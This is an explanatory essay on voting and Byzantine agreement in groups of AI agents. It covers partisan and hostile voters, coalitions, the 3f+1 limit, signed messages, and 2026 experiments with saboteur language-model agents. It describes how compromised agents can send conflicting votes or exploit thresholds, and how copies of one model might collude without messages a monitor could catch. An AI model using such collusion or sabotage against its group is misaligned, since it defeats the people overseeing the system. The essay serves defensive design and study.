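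Recruiting more honest voters also raises the number of fake identities an attacker needs, but only in proportion. If each identity costs $10, outweighing 1,000 honest voters costs about $2,000 at p = 0.6 and $8,000 at p = 0.9. If identities are free, recruitment offers little protection because the attacker can add more. Low turnout among honest voters reduces the number needed. If 30 of 100 honest voters with p = 0.6 don't vote, the attacker needs 14 fake identities instead of 20.

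The problem is worse for AI agents than for people because programs are so easy to copy. An operator that starts every agent in a group can fix the number of voters. A group open to outside agents has to tie votes to something harder to copy, such as a verified person or company, or a deposit. Checking that each agent is a separate program is not enough, since one owner can run a thousand of them. Checking owners does not rule out a large hostile bloc either, because a single flaw in a widely used model could make many honest owners' agents vote wrongly at once.

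## Can honest voters compensate for voters with opposed goals or for coalitions?

Honest voters can often cancel out voters who always back the same side, because those votes are predictable. Voters who want the group to be wrong are harder to offset, especially if they coordinate.

### Voters who always back one side

Suppose three of eleven reviewers vote to accept every program. The other eight judge independently, each correct with probability p = 0.6, and half of all programs deserve acceptance. Under majority rule, the group accepts a program whenever at least three of the eight vote to accept it. The group then judges 95% of good programs correctly but only 32% of bad ones, an average of 63%.

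Requiring eight acceptances instead of six restores most of the lost accuracy. Three acceptances are certain, so a program needs five more, a majority of the other eight reviewers. The group is then right 71% of the time, as often as seven honest reviewers would be on their own.

The eight could also compensate without a new rule, by voting strategically. If seven of them vote as they judge, the eighth decides the outcome only when two of the seven vote to accept and five to reject. Even if her own evidence favours acceptance, the program then has only a 31% chance of being good, so she should vote to reject. If three of the eight always reject, they cancel the three who always accept, and the remaining five get the answer right 68% of the time, compared with 63% when all eight vote as they judge. However, this leaves three reviewers' evidence unused.

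Voters who have no evidence of their own can cancel out opposing votes without wasting any information. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995; published in 1996) studies elections in which some voters know which candidate is better and others know only the prior probability. Suppose the status quo is better with probability 90%, at least one voter knows for certain, and every uninformed voter backs the status quo. An uninformed voter can then be pivotal only if the informed voters have backed the alternative, which they do only when it is better. So she should back it too, but if all the uninformed voters did that, each would have the same reason to switch back to the status quo. They should instead abstain and let the informed voters decide, even though voting is free and they are fairly sure which candidate is better.

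When some voters are partisans, who back one candidate whatever the facts, just enough of the uninformed non-partisans vote to cancel the larger partisan group's lead, and the rest abstain. In one of Feddersen and Pesendorfer's examples, 36% of voters always back one candidate and 28% always back the other. The remaining 36% are independents who want the better candidate, but only a tenth of them know who that is. In a large election, about a quarter of the uninformed independents vote for the candidate with fewer partisans, and the rest abstain. Each candidate then has the votes of 36% of the electorate, so the informed independents decide the election, although they make up only 3.6% of the electorate.

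Feddersen and Pesendorfer show that the better candidate almost surely wins a large election if independents outnumber the difference in size between the two partisan groups. To offset the partisans, some uninformed voters may have to vote for the candidate they think is probably worse. A published comment by Fey and Kim (2000) addressed an error in the paper, but their later, more general model yields the same equilibria for this case. People also seem able to offset partisans to some extent. In *The Swing Voters Curse in the Laboratory*, subjects did so incompletely, but turnout and margins of victory closely tracked the theory.

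To compensate for partisans, the designer needs a good estimate of how many there are and which side they back. If the designer of the eleven-member group requires eight acceptances but the three suspected partisans are honest, the group is right 63% of the time instead of 75%. Its accuracy is just as low when three members really are partisans and the designer ignores them.

### Attackers who know the answer

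A higher threshold can offset a voter who always accepts, but not an attacker who knows the answer, because that attacker accepts bad programs and rejects good ones. With three such attackers among the eleven voters, the group is right 32% of the time under majority rule and 42% of the time if it requires eight acceptances. No acceptance threshold does better than 50%, which the group could achieve by rejecting everything.

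Strategic reasoning doesn't help the honest voters either. One of them is pivotal when five of the other seven are right, because the three attackers then make the vote a five-to-five tie. This is equally likely whichever answer is right, so she learns nothing about the answer from being pivotal and should follow her own evidence. Honest voting is therefore an equilibrium among the eight, even though the attackers win two times out of three.

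If the others can identify one of these attackers, however, they can reverse its vote and be right every time. If the attacker only reverses its own judgement, which is right 60% of the time, reversing its vote again recovers an ordinary honest vote. A partisan's vote contains no evidence to recover. An attacker that expects the others to reverse its vote will stop voting against the truth and can do no better than vote at random, so in the long run exposing an attacker achieves about as much as removing it.

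### Opposed goals

Many hostile voters know no more than the honest ones. *The Swing Voter's Curse with Adversarial Preferences* (Kim and Fey, 2005) adds such voters to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model. Besides partisans, the electorate contains a larger group who want the candidate that fits the facts and a smaller group who want the other candidate. Every voter has the same chance of learning the facts.

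These voters disagree about what the election should achieve, so Kim and Fey compare its outcome with the informed majority's choice, the candidate most voters would prefer if everyone knew the facts. They show that a large election almost surely finds that choice if the two partisan groups differ less in size than the two groups with opposed goals. If the partisans are evenly balanced, even a narrow majority of voters who want the right answer is enough. The votes of its uninformed members cancel those of uninformed opponents, which leaves the decision to the informed voters, most of whom want the right answer.

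When partisans are unbalanced, the election can miss the candidate most voters would choose if they knew the facts. In one example, 30% of voters always back candidate X and 1% always back candidate Y. Another 35% are honest voters, who want the candidate the facts favour, and 34% are opponents, who want the other one. A tenth of all voters know the facts. If the facts favour Y and everyone knew this, 64% would prefer X, yet in one equilibrium Y wins by 50.07% to 49.93%. The uninformed opponents vote for Y without knowing that this defeats their own goal, and their votes offset those of X's partisans. Nearly all the uninformed honest voters abstain, so the informed voters again decide the result.

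Kim and Fey show that up to two-thirds of the electorate can lose in this way. But a designer who wants the right answer would welcome the result, since the 35% who want the right candidate defeat a majority. The same election has another equilibrium in which X wins, and X would always win if more than about 15% of the voters knew the facts.

### Coalitions

In a strong equilibrium, no group of voters, whatever its size, can gain by changing their votes together.

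Coalitions do no harm in large groups where partisan voters are the only obstacle. *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* considers voters who always want to accept, voters who always want to reject, and voters who want to accept in one situation and reject in the other. The voters know the share of each kind, neither partisan group can win alone, and nobody discusses their signals. The paper proves that if partisans always back their side, a way of voting is approximately a strong equilibrium in large groups exactly when it almost surely produces the informed majority's choice. It also proves that such a way of voting always exists.

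For example, suppose 20% of voters always accept a policy, 30% always reject it, and accepting it takes 60% of the votes. The remaining 50% each receive a High signal with probability 0.75 if the risk is high and 0.2 if it is low. If they all follow their signals, the policy gets only 57.5% of the votes when the risk is high, so it fails when it should pass. If they instead accept 96% of the time after a High signal and half the time after a Low one, the policy gets about 62% when the risk is high and 50% when it is low. The group then decides correctly in both cases, and the voters who want the correct decision have no reason to vote differently.

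Coalitions matter much more when voters have opposed goals. *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences* (Deng, Tao and Wang, 2024) describes landlords and tenants voting on a housing tax without knowing whether it will raise or lower rents. Landlords want higher rents and tenants want lower ones, so the two groups want opposite decisions.

Let M be the largest share of its own votes that the majority group can be sure of casting for its preferred option, whichever situation is real. If signals are right with probability p in both situations, M is p, because the majority does best to follow its signals. If one situation is harder to recognise, the majority has to vote against some of its signals to reach M. Suppose a High signal has probability 0.75 when the tax raises rents and 0.5 when it lowers them. Landlords who follow their signals cast 75% of their votes for their preferred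 option when the tax raises rents, but only 50% when it lowers them. If they instead vote for the tax after 80% of High signals and never after a Low one, they cast 60% for their preferred option in both situations, so M is 0.6.

Deng and colleagues prove that, in a large group, majority rule has a strong equilibrium if the majority group's share of the voters exceeds

$$\frac{1}{2M}$$

and that any such equilibrium almost surely gives the informed majority's choice. At or below that share, no strong equilibrium exists. With M = 0.6, the landlords must make up more than five-sixths of the voters.

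If signals are equally accurate in both situations, the hostile minority must be smaller than 1 − 1/(2p). This is the same limit as for attackers who know the answer, even though these opponents know no more than the other voters. Suppose a fifth of the voters are hostile and the rest are right with probability p = 0.6. If the hostile voters all accept, bad programs get 52% of the votes and pass. Raising the threshold to 60% would block them and still pass good programs, which get 68%. But if the hostile voters then all switch to rejecting, good programs get 48% and fail. Each side can always respond to the other, so no arrangement is stable. The harm is smaller than when attackers know the answer, because a bloc that always votes one way makes the group wrong in only one of the two situations.

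Deng and colleagues also propose a rule that works better than majority rule when signals are more accurate in one situation than in the other. Each voter reports which group it belongs to, which signal it received, and how common Low signals would have to be to indicate that the tax lowers rents. The rule uses the median of the reported cutoffs to determine which situation holds, then chooses what the larger group wants in that situation. In the landlord example, this lowers the share of landlords needed from five-sixths to four-fifths. Under mild assumptions, no rule that treats all voters alike can lower it further. If signals are equally accurate in both situations, the new rule has the same limit as majority rule.

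### Coalitions of limited size

The five-sixths requirement assumes that every hostile voter can join one coalition. Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations*, ask how large a coordinated group the majority can withstand when it falls short of that requirement. Their condition is an equilibrium in which the informed majority's choice almost surely wins and no coalition up to a given size can gain appreciably. For large groups with signals that are right 60% of the time in both situations, their results imply these limits:

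| Voters who want the right answer | Largest coalition the equilibrium withstands, as a share of all voters |
|---|---|
| 51% | just under 5.1% |
| 60% | just under 6% |
| 70% | just under 10% |
| 80% | just under 15% |
| more than 83.3% | any size |

The first row is the easiest to check. Suppose the honest 51% follow their signals, while half of their opponents always accept and the other half always reject. The right option gets 0.6 × 51% + 24.5% = 55.1% of the votes in either situation. Opponents who make up 5.1% of all voters would have to switch sides together to defeat it.

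This result describes the best equilibrium, and the opponents need not divide in the way it assumes. If each opponent reverses its own judgement, the right option gets only 50.2% of the vote. It still wins in a large enough group, but a coalition of 0.5% of the voters could then overturn the result by all voting the same way. The table is therefore a poor guide to how much coordination a designer can safely allow.

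Members of a coalition may also lose their reason to stay in it once they see their signals. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (Han, Tao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes coalitions whose members expect to gain before they see their signals from those whose members still expect to gain afterwards, whatever signal they see. In one example, 100 workers label items "high" or "low" and earn more when their labels agree with other workers'. With the example's payments, a coalition that agrees beforehand to report "high" whatever its members see raises their expected earnings if it has at least 28 members. But a member who then sees a low signal expects to earn less than if everyone had been honest, unless the coalition has at least 45 members. Paying AI agents for agreeing with each other could create the same incentive to collude.

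### Groups with both rational and Byzantine members

All the coalitions above consist of voters who pursue a goal. A real group may also contain members that malfunction or do damage for no gain, and two frameworks from computer science model such members alongside rational ones.

Aiyer and colleagues (2005) proposed the Byzantine-altruistic-rational model for services that depend on many separately owned computers, such as a backup service whose members store each other's files. Altruistic members follow the agreed procedure even if they could gain by breaking it. Rational members follow it only when it serves their interests, so they might discard other people's files to save space. Byzantine members may do anything. A good procedure has to make cooperation worthwhile for the rational members and keep working despite the Byzantine ones.

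In a vote, an altruistic reviewer reports its judgement because its instructions require it to, while a rational one might vote with the prior to improve its own score. A larger reward for correct votes on rare faults might change the rational reviewer's vote, but it would not affect a Byzantine reviewer.

Abraham and colleagues (2006) defined equilibria that are robust to k colluders and f arbitrary members. In such an equilibrium, no coalition of up to k members can gain by deviating, and no set of up to f members can make the others worse off, whatever it does. An equilibrium can meet one requirement and fail the other. For example, eleven reviewers might all want the right answer, each have a 0.6 probability of being right in both situations, and decide by majority. No coalition of them, even all eleven, can improve on honest voting, because the majority already makes the best use of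 the evidence. But the second requirement fails even for f = 1, because a single attacker who knows the answer can lower the group's accuracy from 75% to 63% by voting against it.

A voting group can realistically meet the second requirement only if it allows a small loss, such as the one that two attackers cause among 101 voters. According to Han and colleagues, Abraham and colleagues' 2006 work also assumes that members have complete information about their preferences. Voters who don't know which option is better lack that information.

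### What AI agents would have to know about each other

These results apply to AI agents only if the agents or their designer know how many members always back one side, how many want the wrong answer, and how accurate the honest members are in each situation. The theorems mostly assume that every voter knows these things. An operator that wrote all the instructions may know what goals it tried to give its agents, but not which agents an attacker has since compromised.

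Feddersen and Pesendorfer's solution also requires uninformed voters to know that they are uninformed. An overconfident agent would vote when it should abstain, and many voting systems don't let agents abstain. Designers could allow abstention and check whether the agents that abstain would have answered least accurately.

Limits on coalition size may be the hardest to apply. Human voters usually have to communicate to coordinate, but copies of one model with the same hidden goal might all choose "accept" because they reason alike. Monitoring their messages would not reveal such a coalition. A cautious designer should count all copies of a model as one potential coalition. In many current groups, that coalition would include every member.

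It is usually easier to give this knowledge to the designer than to every agent. A designer who knows that three of eleven reviewers always accept can require eight acceptances and tell the others to report what they find. But this may not work if hostile agents can change their votes after learning the threshold. In the earlier example, a 60% threshold stopped a bloc that always accepted but failed when the same bloc always rejected. Keeping the threshold secret makes it harder for hostile agents to know which way to vote, at least until they can infer the threshold from past decisions.

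## Why does agreement without a trusted vote counter need more than two-thirds honest members?

A trusted counter collects one ballot from each voter and announces the same result to everybody. Without a counter, the members tell each other how they vote, so a hostile member can tell different members different things. Suppose five reviewers exchange votes on a program, and the four honest ones split two against two. The fifth tells two of them that it votes "bug" and the other two that it votes "no bug". The first two then count three votes to two for "bug", and the other two count three to two for "no bug". All four follow majority rule, but two will block the program and two will release it.

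Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, studied this problem for computers that must work together even if some are broken. They wanted every honest member to end up with the same list of everyone's votes, in which each honest member's entry is its real vote. A hostile member's entry can be anything, as long as it is the same on every list. Once the honest members share a list, they can all apply the same counting rule to it and get the same result. Pease and colleagues proved that a procedure can guarantee this against f faulty members only if the group has at least

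$$n \ge 3f + 1$$

members. The honest members must therefore make up more than two-thirds of the group.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gave the problem its usual name. It describes generals camped around an enemy city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. Computer scientists now judge procedures for reaching agreement by three properties. Agreement means that all honest members reach the same decision, and liveness means that they reach a decision at all. Validity ties the decision to what the honest members proposed. For example, if they all propose "bug", the decision must be "bug".

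### Three members and one traitor

In Lamport and colleagues' version, a commander sends an order to the other generals, his lieutenants. All honest lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is honest, it must be the order he sent. A group can vote this way by having each member take a turn as commander and send its vote as the order.

Suppose there are only two lieutenants. The first hears "attack" from the commander, but the second tells him the commander said "retreat". Either the commander is honest and the second lieutenant is lying, or the commander is a traitor who gave them different orders. The first lieutenant receives the same messages in both cases, so he must act the same way in both. He has to attack, because the commander may be honest.

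If the commander is the traitor, however, the second lieutenant hears "retreat" from the commander and "attack" from his colleague. By the same reasoning, he has to retreat, so the two honest lieutenants do opposite things. A traitor can keep his story consistent through further discussion, and Pease and colleagues proved that the task remains impossible even with unlimited rounds of messages.

The same result rules out larger groups in which a third of the members are traitors. Suppose some procedure allowed six members to withstand two traitors. Three generals could then run it by each simulating two of the members. A single traitor would control only two of the six simulated members, so the procedure would still work and the three generals could withstand one traitor, which is impossible. The same argument applies to any group of 3f or fewer members with f traitors, if each general simulates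 at most f members.

### Why a fourth member helps

Four members, one of them a traitor, can reach agreement in two rounds of messages. In the first round, each member sends its vote to the others, and in the second, each passes on the votes it received. Each member then has three reports of every other member's vote and records whichever version appears at least twice.

Suppose reviewers A, B and C are honest, and D tells A and C "bug" but tells B "no bug". After the second round, A, B and C each hold the same three reports of D's vote, two for "bug" and one for "no bug", so they all record "bug". D can't change the result by lying about the others' votes either, because B, for example, hears A's vote from both A and C, and these two reports outnumber a false one from D. With only three members, B would have one true report and one false one, and couldn't tell which was true.

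With more traitors, members need reports about reports, such as "A told me that B told it that C votes 'bug'". With ten members and three traitors, Lamport and colleagues' procedure takes four rounds and up to 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 messages to settle a single member's vote. Later methods need far fewer messages. *On the Validity of Consensus* (2023) presents one in which the number of messages grows only with the square of the group's size.

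### An honest majority is not enough

Another way to see where 3f + 1 comes from is to ask how many endorsements a decision should need. Up to f members may stay silent, so a group that insists on more than n − f endorsements may never decide anything. With n = 3f + 1, it can require 2f + 1. Any two groups of that size share at least

$$2(2f+1) - (3f+1) = f + 1$$

members, and at least one of these must be honest. If honest members never endorse two different decisions, two decisions can't both get enough endorsements. For example, any two groups of seven among ten members have at least four members in common, and at most three of those are traitors. Pease and colleagues use a version of this argument in their original proof.

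With only 3f members, the group can require at most 2f endorsements, and two groups of that size may share only f members. If those f are traitors, they can tell half of the honest members that they endorse one decision and tell the other half that they endorse a different one.

Agreement without a trusted vote counter takes more than an honest majority. In a group of seven with three traitors, the four honest members are a majority, but they still can't be sure of agreeing. Two groups of four among the seven may share only one member, and that member may be a traitor who has told the two groups different things. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) explains the need for 3f + 1 members, where f is the number of traitors, by saying that it lets the honest agents form a strict majority. It does, but 2f + 1 members would already be enough for that.

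A trusted counter removes this problem, and *Byzantine Game Theory* (2025) calls the task "essentially trivial" in that case. According to Lamport's later note on the 1980 paper, engineers had generally assumed that a three-processor system could tolerate one faulty processor.

### Signed messages

A member's signature lets others prove what it told them. If the traitorous commander signs both of his orders, the lieutenants can show them to each other. Both then know he is a traitor and can fall back on the same default, such as retreating. With signatures, three members can therefore withstand one traitor. Lamport and colleagues show that if nobody can forge signatures, honest members can agree on a common list however many traitors there are.

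Agreeing on a list doesn't guarantee that the list is worth voting on, so traitors must still be fewer than half of the voters, as with a trusted counter. With f traitors, the group therefore needs at least 2f + 1 members, the number that Lamport's note gives for systems with signatures.

According to the same note, engineers often use 3f + 1 processors unnecessarily because they think signatures require too much computation. Signatures that only have to withstand random faults can be very simple. But AI agents may face a deliberate attacker, so they need cryptographic signatures. They should also number their messages, or an attacker could resend an honest agent's signed vote from an earlier question.

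Even with signatures, agreement can take several rounds. In Lamport and colleagues' signed procedure, every member who passes on an order adds its own signature. If there were f traitors and the procedure stopped after f rounds, the traitors could pass a second signed order among themselves and show it to one honest member in the last round, too late for that member to tell the others. With f + 1 rounds, any order that arrives in the last round carries f + 1 signatures, so at least one signer is honest and has already shown the order to everyone. Lamport and colleagues credit Fischer and Lynch with proving that no procedure that withstands f traitors can always finish in fewer than f + 1 rounds.

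Traitors also cannot tell members different things if every message reaches all members in the same form. *Exact Fault-Tolerant Consensus with Voting Validity* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses this assumption to let its voting procedures withstand more faulty members. For AI agents, a shared transcript might meet this condition if whoever keeps it shows everyone the same copy. Lamport and colleagues warn that a similar shortcut fails in hardware, because a faulty part can put a borderline signal on a shared wire that some processors read as 0 and others as 1. Similarly, a hostile agent could write an ambiguous sentence that some language models read as approval and others as an objection. Ballots with fixed options would make this harder.

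### Slow messages and missing links

All these procedures assume that a member can tell when another has failed to send a message. In practice this means setting a deadline, which works only if there is a known limit on how long a message from an honest member can take. Language models' response times vary widely, so with a short deadline, some honest agents would count towards f.

If messages can be arbitrarily late, signatures no longer help a group with fewer than 3f + 1 members. Suppose six agents include two traitors. Two of the honest agents propose "bug", the other two propose "no bug", and messages between these pairs are slow. The traitors send signed "bug" votes to the first pair and signed "no bug" votes to the second. Each agent in the first pair now has four "bug" votes, including its own, and no others. It can't wait for the remaining two agents, because they may be traitors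 who will never answer. If they are, every honest agent has proposed "bug" and validity requires that decision. The first pair decides "bug", and the second decides "no bug" for the same reason. The conflicting signed votes would expose the traitors only after both pairs have decided.

A seventh agent prevents this split, since each agent can then wait to hear from five of the seven, and any two groups of five share at least one honest member. But the group may now wait forever, because if messages can be arbitrarily late and even one member may fail, no procedure without random choices can guarantee that the group reaches agreement (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985). Procedures that use random choices can overcome this limit. Melnyk, Wang and Wattenhofer (2018), in *Byzantine Preferential Voting*, report that the first of these could take exponential time on average, and that later work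 reduced this to polynomial time.

Members may also be unable to message each other directly. Anand and Pappas cite a result by Dolev that agreement then requires f < κ/2 as well as 3f + 1 members, where κ is the smallest number of members whose removal would split the network. Two honest members then have at least 2f + 1 separate routes between them, and traitors can be on at most f of these, so most copies of a message arrive unaltered. Ten agents with three traitors need κ to be at least seven, so each agent needs direct links to at least seven of the other nine.

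Many groups of AI agents send all their messages through one coordinating program. Removing that program would cut every agent off from the others, so κ is 1 and the group can't guarantee agreement against even one traitor, which might be the coordinator. If the coordinator is certain to be honest, it is a trusted counter and the group doesn't need these procedures. With signatures, the honest members only have to be linked to each other through honest members, but a traitorous coordinator could still block every message.

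In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) use a different measure of how well connected a network is. They say it gives the same protection with fewer links, which matters for language models because every link adds text for the agents to read.

### Agreeing on a number

Some groups need to agree on a number, such as the probability that a program has a bug, and can accept small differences. Anand and Pappas describe a method from 1986 that runs for several rounds. In each round, every member sends out its number, discards the f highest and f lowest of the numbers it has (including its own), and moves to a value based on the rest, such as their average.

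For example, suppose five honest agents put the probability of a bug at 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, and two traitors report 0% to some of them and 100% to others. An honest agent that hears 0% twice discards those two reports and the two highest, 50% and 60%, then moves to 30%, the average of 20%, 30% and 40%. One that hears 100% twice moves to 50%. The largest gap between honest agents falls from 40 points to 20.

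With simple averaging, the largest gap between honest members after a round is at most

$$\frac{f}{n-2f}$$

times the gap before it. Two members' lists differ in at most f entries, and each member averages the n − 2f numbers it has left. This fraction is below 1 exactly when n is greater than 3f. For seven agents and two traitors it is 2/3, so ten rounds are enough to shrink a gap of 40 points to less than one. Accepting approximate agreement doesn't reduce the number of honest members needed. Lamport and colleagues proved that generals who only have to attack within ten minutes of each other still need more than two-thirds of their number to be loyal.

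Trimming keeps every honest member's number within the range of the honest members' original numbers. The others discard a traitor's more extreme report unless enough honest members hold equally extreme views. But traitors can still move the result within that range. If both traitors in the example report 0% to everybody, all five honest agents agree on 30% in the first round, which is 10 points below the average of their original numbers.

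Trimming also doesn't change the result of a yes-or-no vote. If the votes are six to four and each member discards three from each side, the remaining votes are three to one, and the same side wins. For answers in words, which have no highest or lowest, Lee and colleagues have each agent score its neighbours' answers and discard some of those that score worst. The result depends on how well the agents judge answers.

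### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Ten agents with three traitors satisfy the 3f + 1 condition, so with prompt messages the seven honest agents can agree on one list of ten votes. Suppose each honest agent is right with probability p = 0.6, and the three traitors know the right answer and vote against it. A strict majority for the right answer takes six correct votes, which must all come from the seven honest agents. The probability of that is

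$$7 \times 0.6^6 \times 0.4 + 0.6^7 \approx 0.16$$

The list has a majority for the wrong answer 58% of the time and a tie 26% of the time. The agreement procedure works correctly in every case, so an operator who asks all seven honest agents for the result will get the same answer from each, even when that answer is wrong.

Lamport and colleagues wanted to ensure that a few traitors couldn't make the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but they didn't try to define a bad plan. They argued that traitors can change a majority vote only if the loyal generals are almost equally divided, "in which case neither decision could be called bad". That is reasonable if both plans are workable, but a program either has a bug or doesn't, so when honest reviewers are evenly divided, half of them are wrong. Traitors can also affect less even votes. In the example, a majority of the honest agents is right 71%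 of the time, but the traitors overturn that majority when it is four to three and force a tie when it is five to two.

Agreement requires a limit on the share of traitors because traitors can send conflicting messages, and this limit doesn't depend on p. Accuracy has a separate limit, the earlier 1 − 1/(2p), which applies even with a trusted counter.

| p | Share of traitors must be below this for agreement (no signatures) | Share must be below this for a large majority to be right | Ten agents with three traitors: strict majority is right |
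|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 16% |
| 0.75 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 44% |
| 0.9 | 1/3 | 4/9 | 85% |

If p = 0.6 and a quarter of a large group are traitors, the honest members can agree, but almost certainly on the wrong answer. If p = 0.9 and 40% are traitors, a trusted counter would almost certainly announce the right answer, but without one the honest members may not agree at all. Signatures would let them agree, but wouldn't make anyone's vote more accurate. The limit on the share of traitors for reaching agreement and the limit for getting the right answer happen to be the same at p = 0.75.

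The word "honest" causes part of the confusion between agreement and truth. In the classical theory, a member that follows the procedure is honest even if its answer is wrong, but Lee and colleagues count such a member as Byzantine too. By their definition, the ten agents include nearly six Byzantine members on average (the three traitors plus 40% of the other seven), far above the one-third limit.

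### When there are many possible answers

The usual validity condition applies only if all honest members propose the same answer. With two options and p = 0.6, seven honest agents all propose the same answer only 3% of the time. The rest of the time, the condition allows either decision.

When the honest agents are divided between two options, at least one of them proposed whatever the group decides. With more options, the group can decide on something no honest agent proposed. Suppose the agents are looking for the faulty line in a program. Six honest agents name line 40, one names line 52, and the traitors name line 99. A procedure that selects line 99 still satisfies the condition, because the honest agents aren't unanimous.

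Designers can't fix this by requiring the decision to be one that a member proposed, because line 99 would pass that test. The requirement may not even make sense. *Time-Free and Timer-Based Assumptions Can Be Combined to Solve Authenticated Byzantine Consensus* (2015) points out that a Byzantine member can propose different values to different members, so it may have no single proposed value.

A stronger condition requires that at least one honest member proposed the decision. Xu and colleagues cite a proof by Neiger that no procedure can guarantee this unless the number of agents is greater than the number of traitors times the number of options. Suppose twelve agents include three traitors, and each of four options gets three votes. Any of the four sets of three voters could be the traitors, so whichever option the group picks may be one that no honest agent proposed. Ten agents with three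 traitors can meet the condition with up to three options, but not with four. For questions with open-ended answers, no group is large enough to guarantee it.

The guarantee is easier to get when the honest agents mostly agree. Any answer with more than f votes on the common list must have at least one honest supporter, so the ten agents could accept only answers with four or more votes. In the example, line 40 would qualify and line 99 would not. But when honest answers are widely scattered, there may be no answer with four votes, and then the group can't decide. This would be more likely if agents worded the same answer differently, unless the group first worked out which answers are equivalent.

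### Voting rules for groups without a counter

Requiring a decision to have one honest supporter is a low standard. Xu and colleagues study a much higher one they call voting validity, which requires the group to choose the answer with the most votes among the honest members. They observe that distributed computing research has usually focused on whether members agree rather than what they agree on.

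In their example, which uses the same numbers as before, seven honest members cast three votes for option 0, two for option 1 and one each for options 2 and 3. If the three traitors all vote for option 1, it wins by five votes to three. The honest members' first choice loses because nobody can tell which votes came from traitors. Xu and colleagues prove that a group can be sure of choosing the honest members' favourite only if that option leads the runner-up by more than f honest votes. Tseng, in *Voting in the presence of byzantine faults*, had already proved impossibility results for voting without a central counter. According to Xu and colleagues, one of these results shows that no procedure can always find the honest favourite if even one voter may be Byzantine. Tseng therefore proposed two weaker standards that voting procedures can meet.

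Xu and colleagues' other solution is to allow the group to reach no decision. Each member backs an answer only if it leads by more than f votes in that member's own count. Traitors can add at most f votes to an answer, so any answer that passes this test must also lead among the honest members. The honest members' favourite is sure to pass only if it leads by more than 2f votes among them, because the traitors can all vote for the runner-up.

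This rule protects the honest members' choice, but that choice may be wrong. Suppose the ten agents with p = 0.6 share a common list and accept only an answer that leads by at least four votes. They then choose the right answer 3% of the time and the wrong one 29% of the time, and make no decision the other 68% of the time. Whenever they choose wrongly, most of the honest agents are wrong too. The rule stops the traitors from overturning a correct honest majority, which they do 29% of the time under simple majority rule, but it lets them block nearly every correct decision. The rule makes sense if someone can examine the undecided cases and if p is high enough for the honest majority to be reliable.

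Melnyk and colleagues extend Byzantine agreement to voters who rank several options. They require that if every honest voter ranks A above B, the group's ranking does too. Settling each pair of options by a separate majority vote can fail, because A may beat B, B may beat C and C may beat A. Their procedure avoids this by having f + 1 members take turns proposing a complete ranking. Before each turn, members exchange their rankings and fix the order of any pair on which enough of them agree. They adopt the proposed ranking if it respects those fixed pairs. At most f members are traitors, so at least one proposer is honest, and all honest members adopt that proposer's ranking. They then agree on every pair, so a traitor who proposes later can't change their ranking.

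That procedure ensures agreement, but the agreed ranking may match the honest voters' rankings poorly. Melnyk and colleagues also look for the ranking that disagrees with the honest voters' rankings on as few pairs as possible. They prove that no procedure without random choices can always find it. In the worst case, the group's ranking has n/(n − 2f) times as many disagreements as the best one, and they give a procedure that never does worse. With ten voters (n) and three traitors (f), the factor is 2.5.

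A vote between two options shows where this figure comes from. If five honest voters prefer A, two prefer B and three traitors vote for B, the options tie at five votes each. The honest voters would see the same tie if five of them preferred B, two preferred A and the traitors voted for A. Because they cannot tell these cases apart, in the first case they may choose B, which five of them oppose, instead of A, which only two oppose.

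A trusted counter would see the same tie and could do no better. *Byzantine Game Theory* reports that, in recent results, the problem is often about as hard for a trusted counter as for the members on their own. If enough members are honest, an agreement procedure can replace the counter, but traitors can still vote.

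## Can groups of language-model agents reach agreement with saboteurs among them?

The classical procedures guarantee agreement only if the honest members follow them exactly. Most groups of language-model agents have no such procedure, and their designer simply tells them to agree and lets them talk. In experiments from 2026, small models often failed to agree even when every agent was honest, and did worse with a single saboteur, an agent instructed to prevent agreement. Some newer models agree much more often, but the strongest ones have been tested only without saboteurs.

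### Settling on any number

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to settle on a whole number between 0 and 50. Each honest agent started with a random number and had no reason to prefer it to any other. In every round, each agent announced a number to all the others with a short explanation, then voted to stop or continue. A run ended when two-thirds of all agents voted to stop, and it succeeded if all honest agents then held the same number and at least one of them had started with it. A run that hadn't ended this way after 50 rounds counted as no decision.

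Even without saboteurs, the agents reached agreement in only 41.6% of 600 runs. They would have agreed by the second round if every agent had copied the first number that agent 1 announced, but they had no such rule. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. Across both models, 46.6% of groups of four succeeded, but only 33.3% of groups of sixteen.

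An older experiment suggests why size matters. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave agents two options with nothing to choose between them. One agent at a time saw everybody's current choice and chose again. If m is the share of agents backing option A minus the share backing B, the probability that the agent picked A was close to

$$P(m) = \frac{1 + \tanh(\beta m)}{2}$$

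β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. At β = 2, an agent that sees a 60–40 split joins the larger side 69% of the time, and one that sees complete agreement joins it 98% of the time. A group of 50 needs a β of about 2 to reach full agreement quickly. Groups of 50 agents running on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo agreed in all 20 runs, while those on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did. For most models, β fell as the group grew, so agreement became practically unattainable above some size. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and about 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo.

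Their groups contained no saboteurs, but the formula suggests that a few could do harm without making clever arguments. If ten of the 50 agents always back option B, m can't rise above 0.6. At β = 2, an honest agent then picks B 8% of the time even when all the other honest agents back A, compared with 2% if nobody backs B. With 40 honest agents, a few would nearly always pick B.

### What a warning costs

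In some runs without saboteurs, Berdoz and colleagues warned the agents that others might be malicious. With the warning, Qwen3-14B's success rate was 59.1% instead of 75.4%, and its groups took twice as long to agree.

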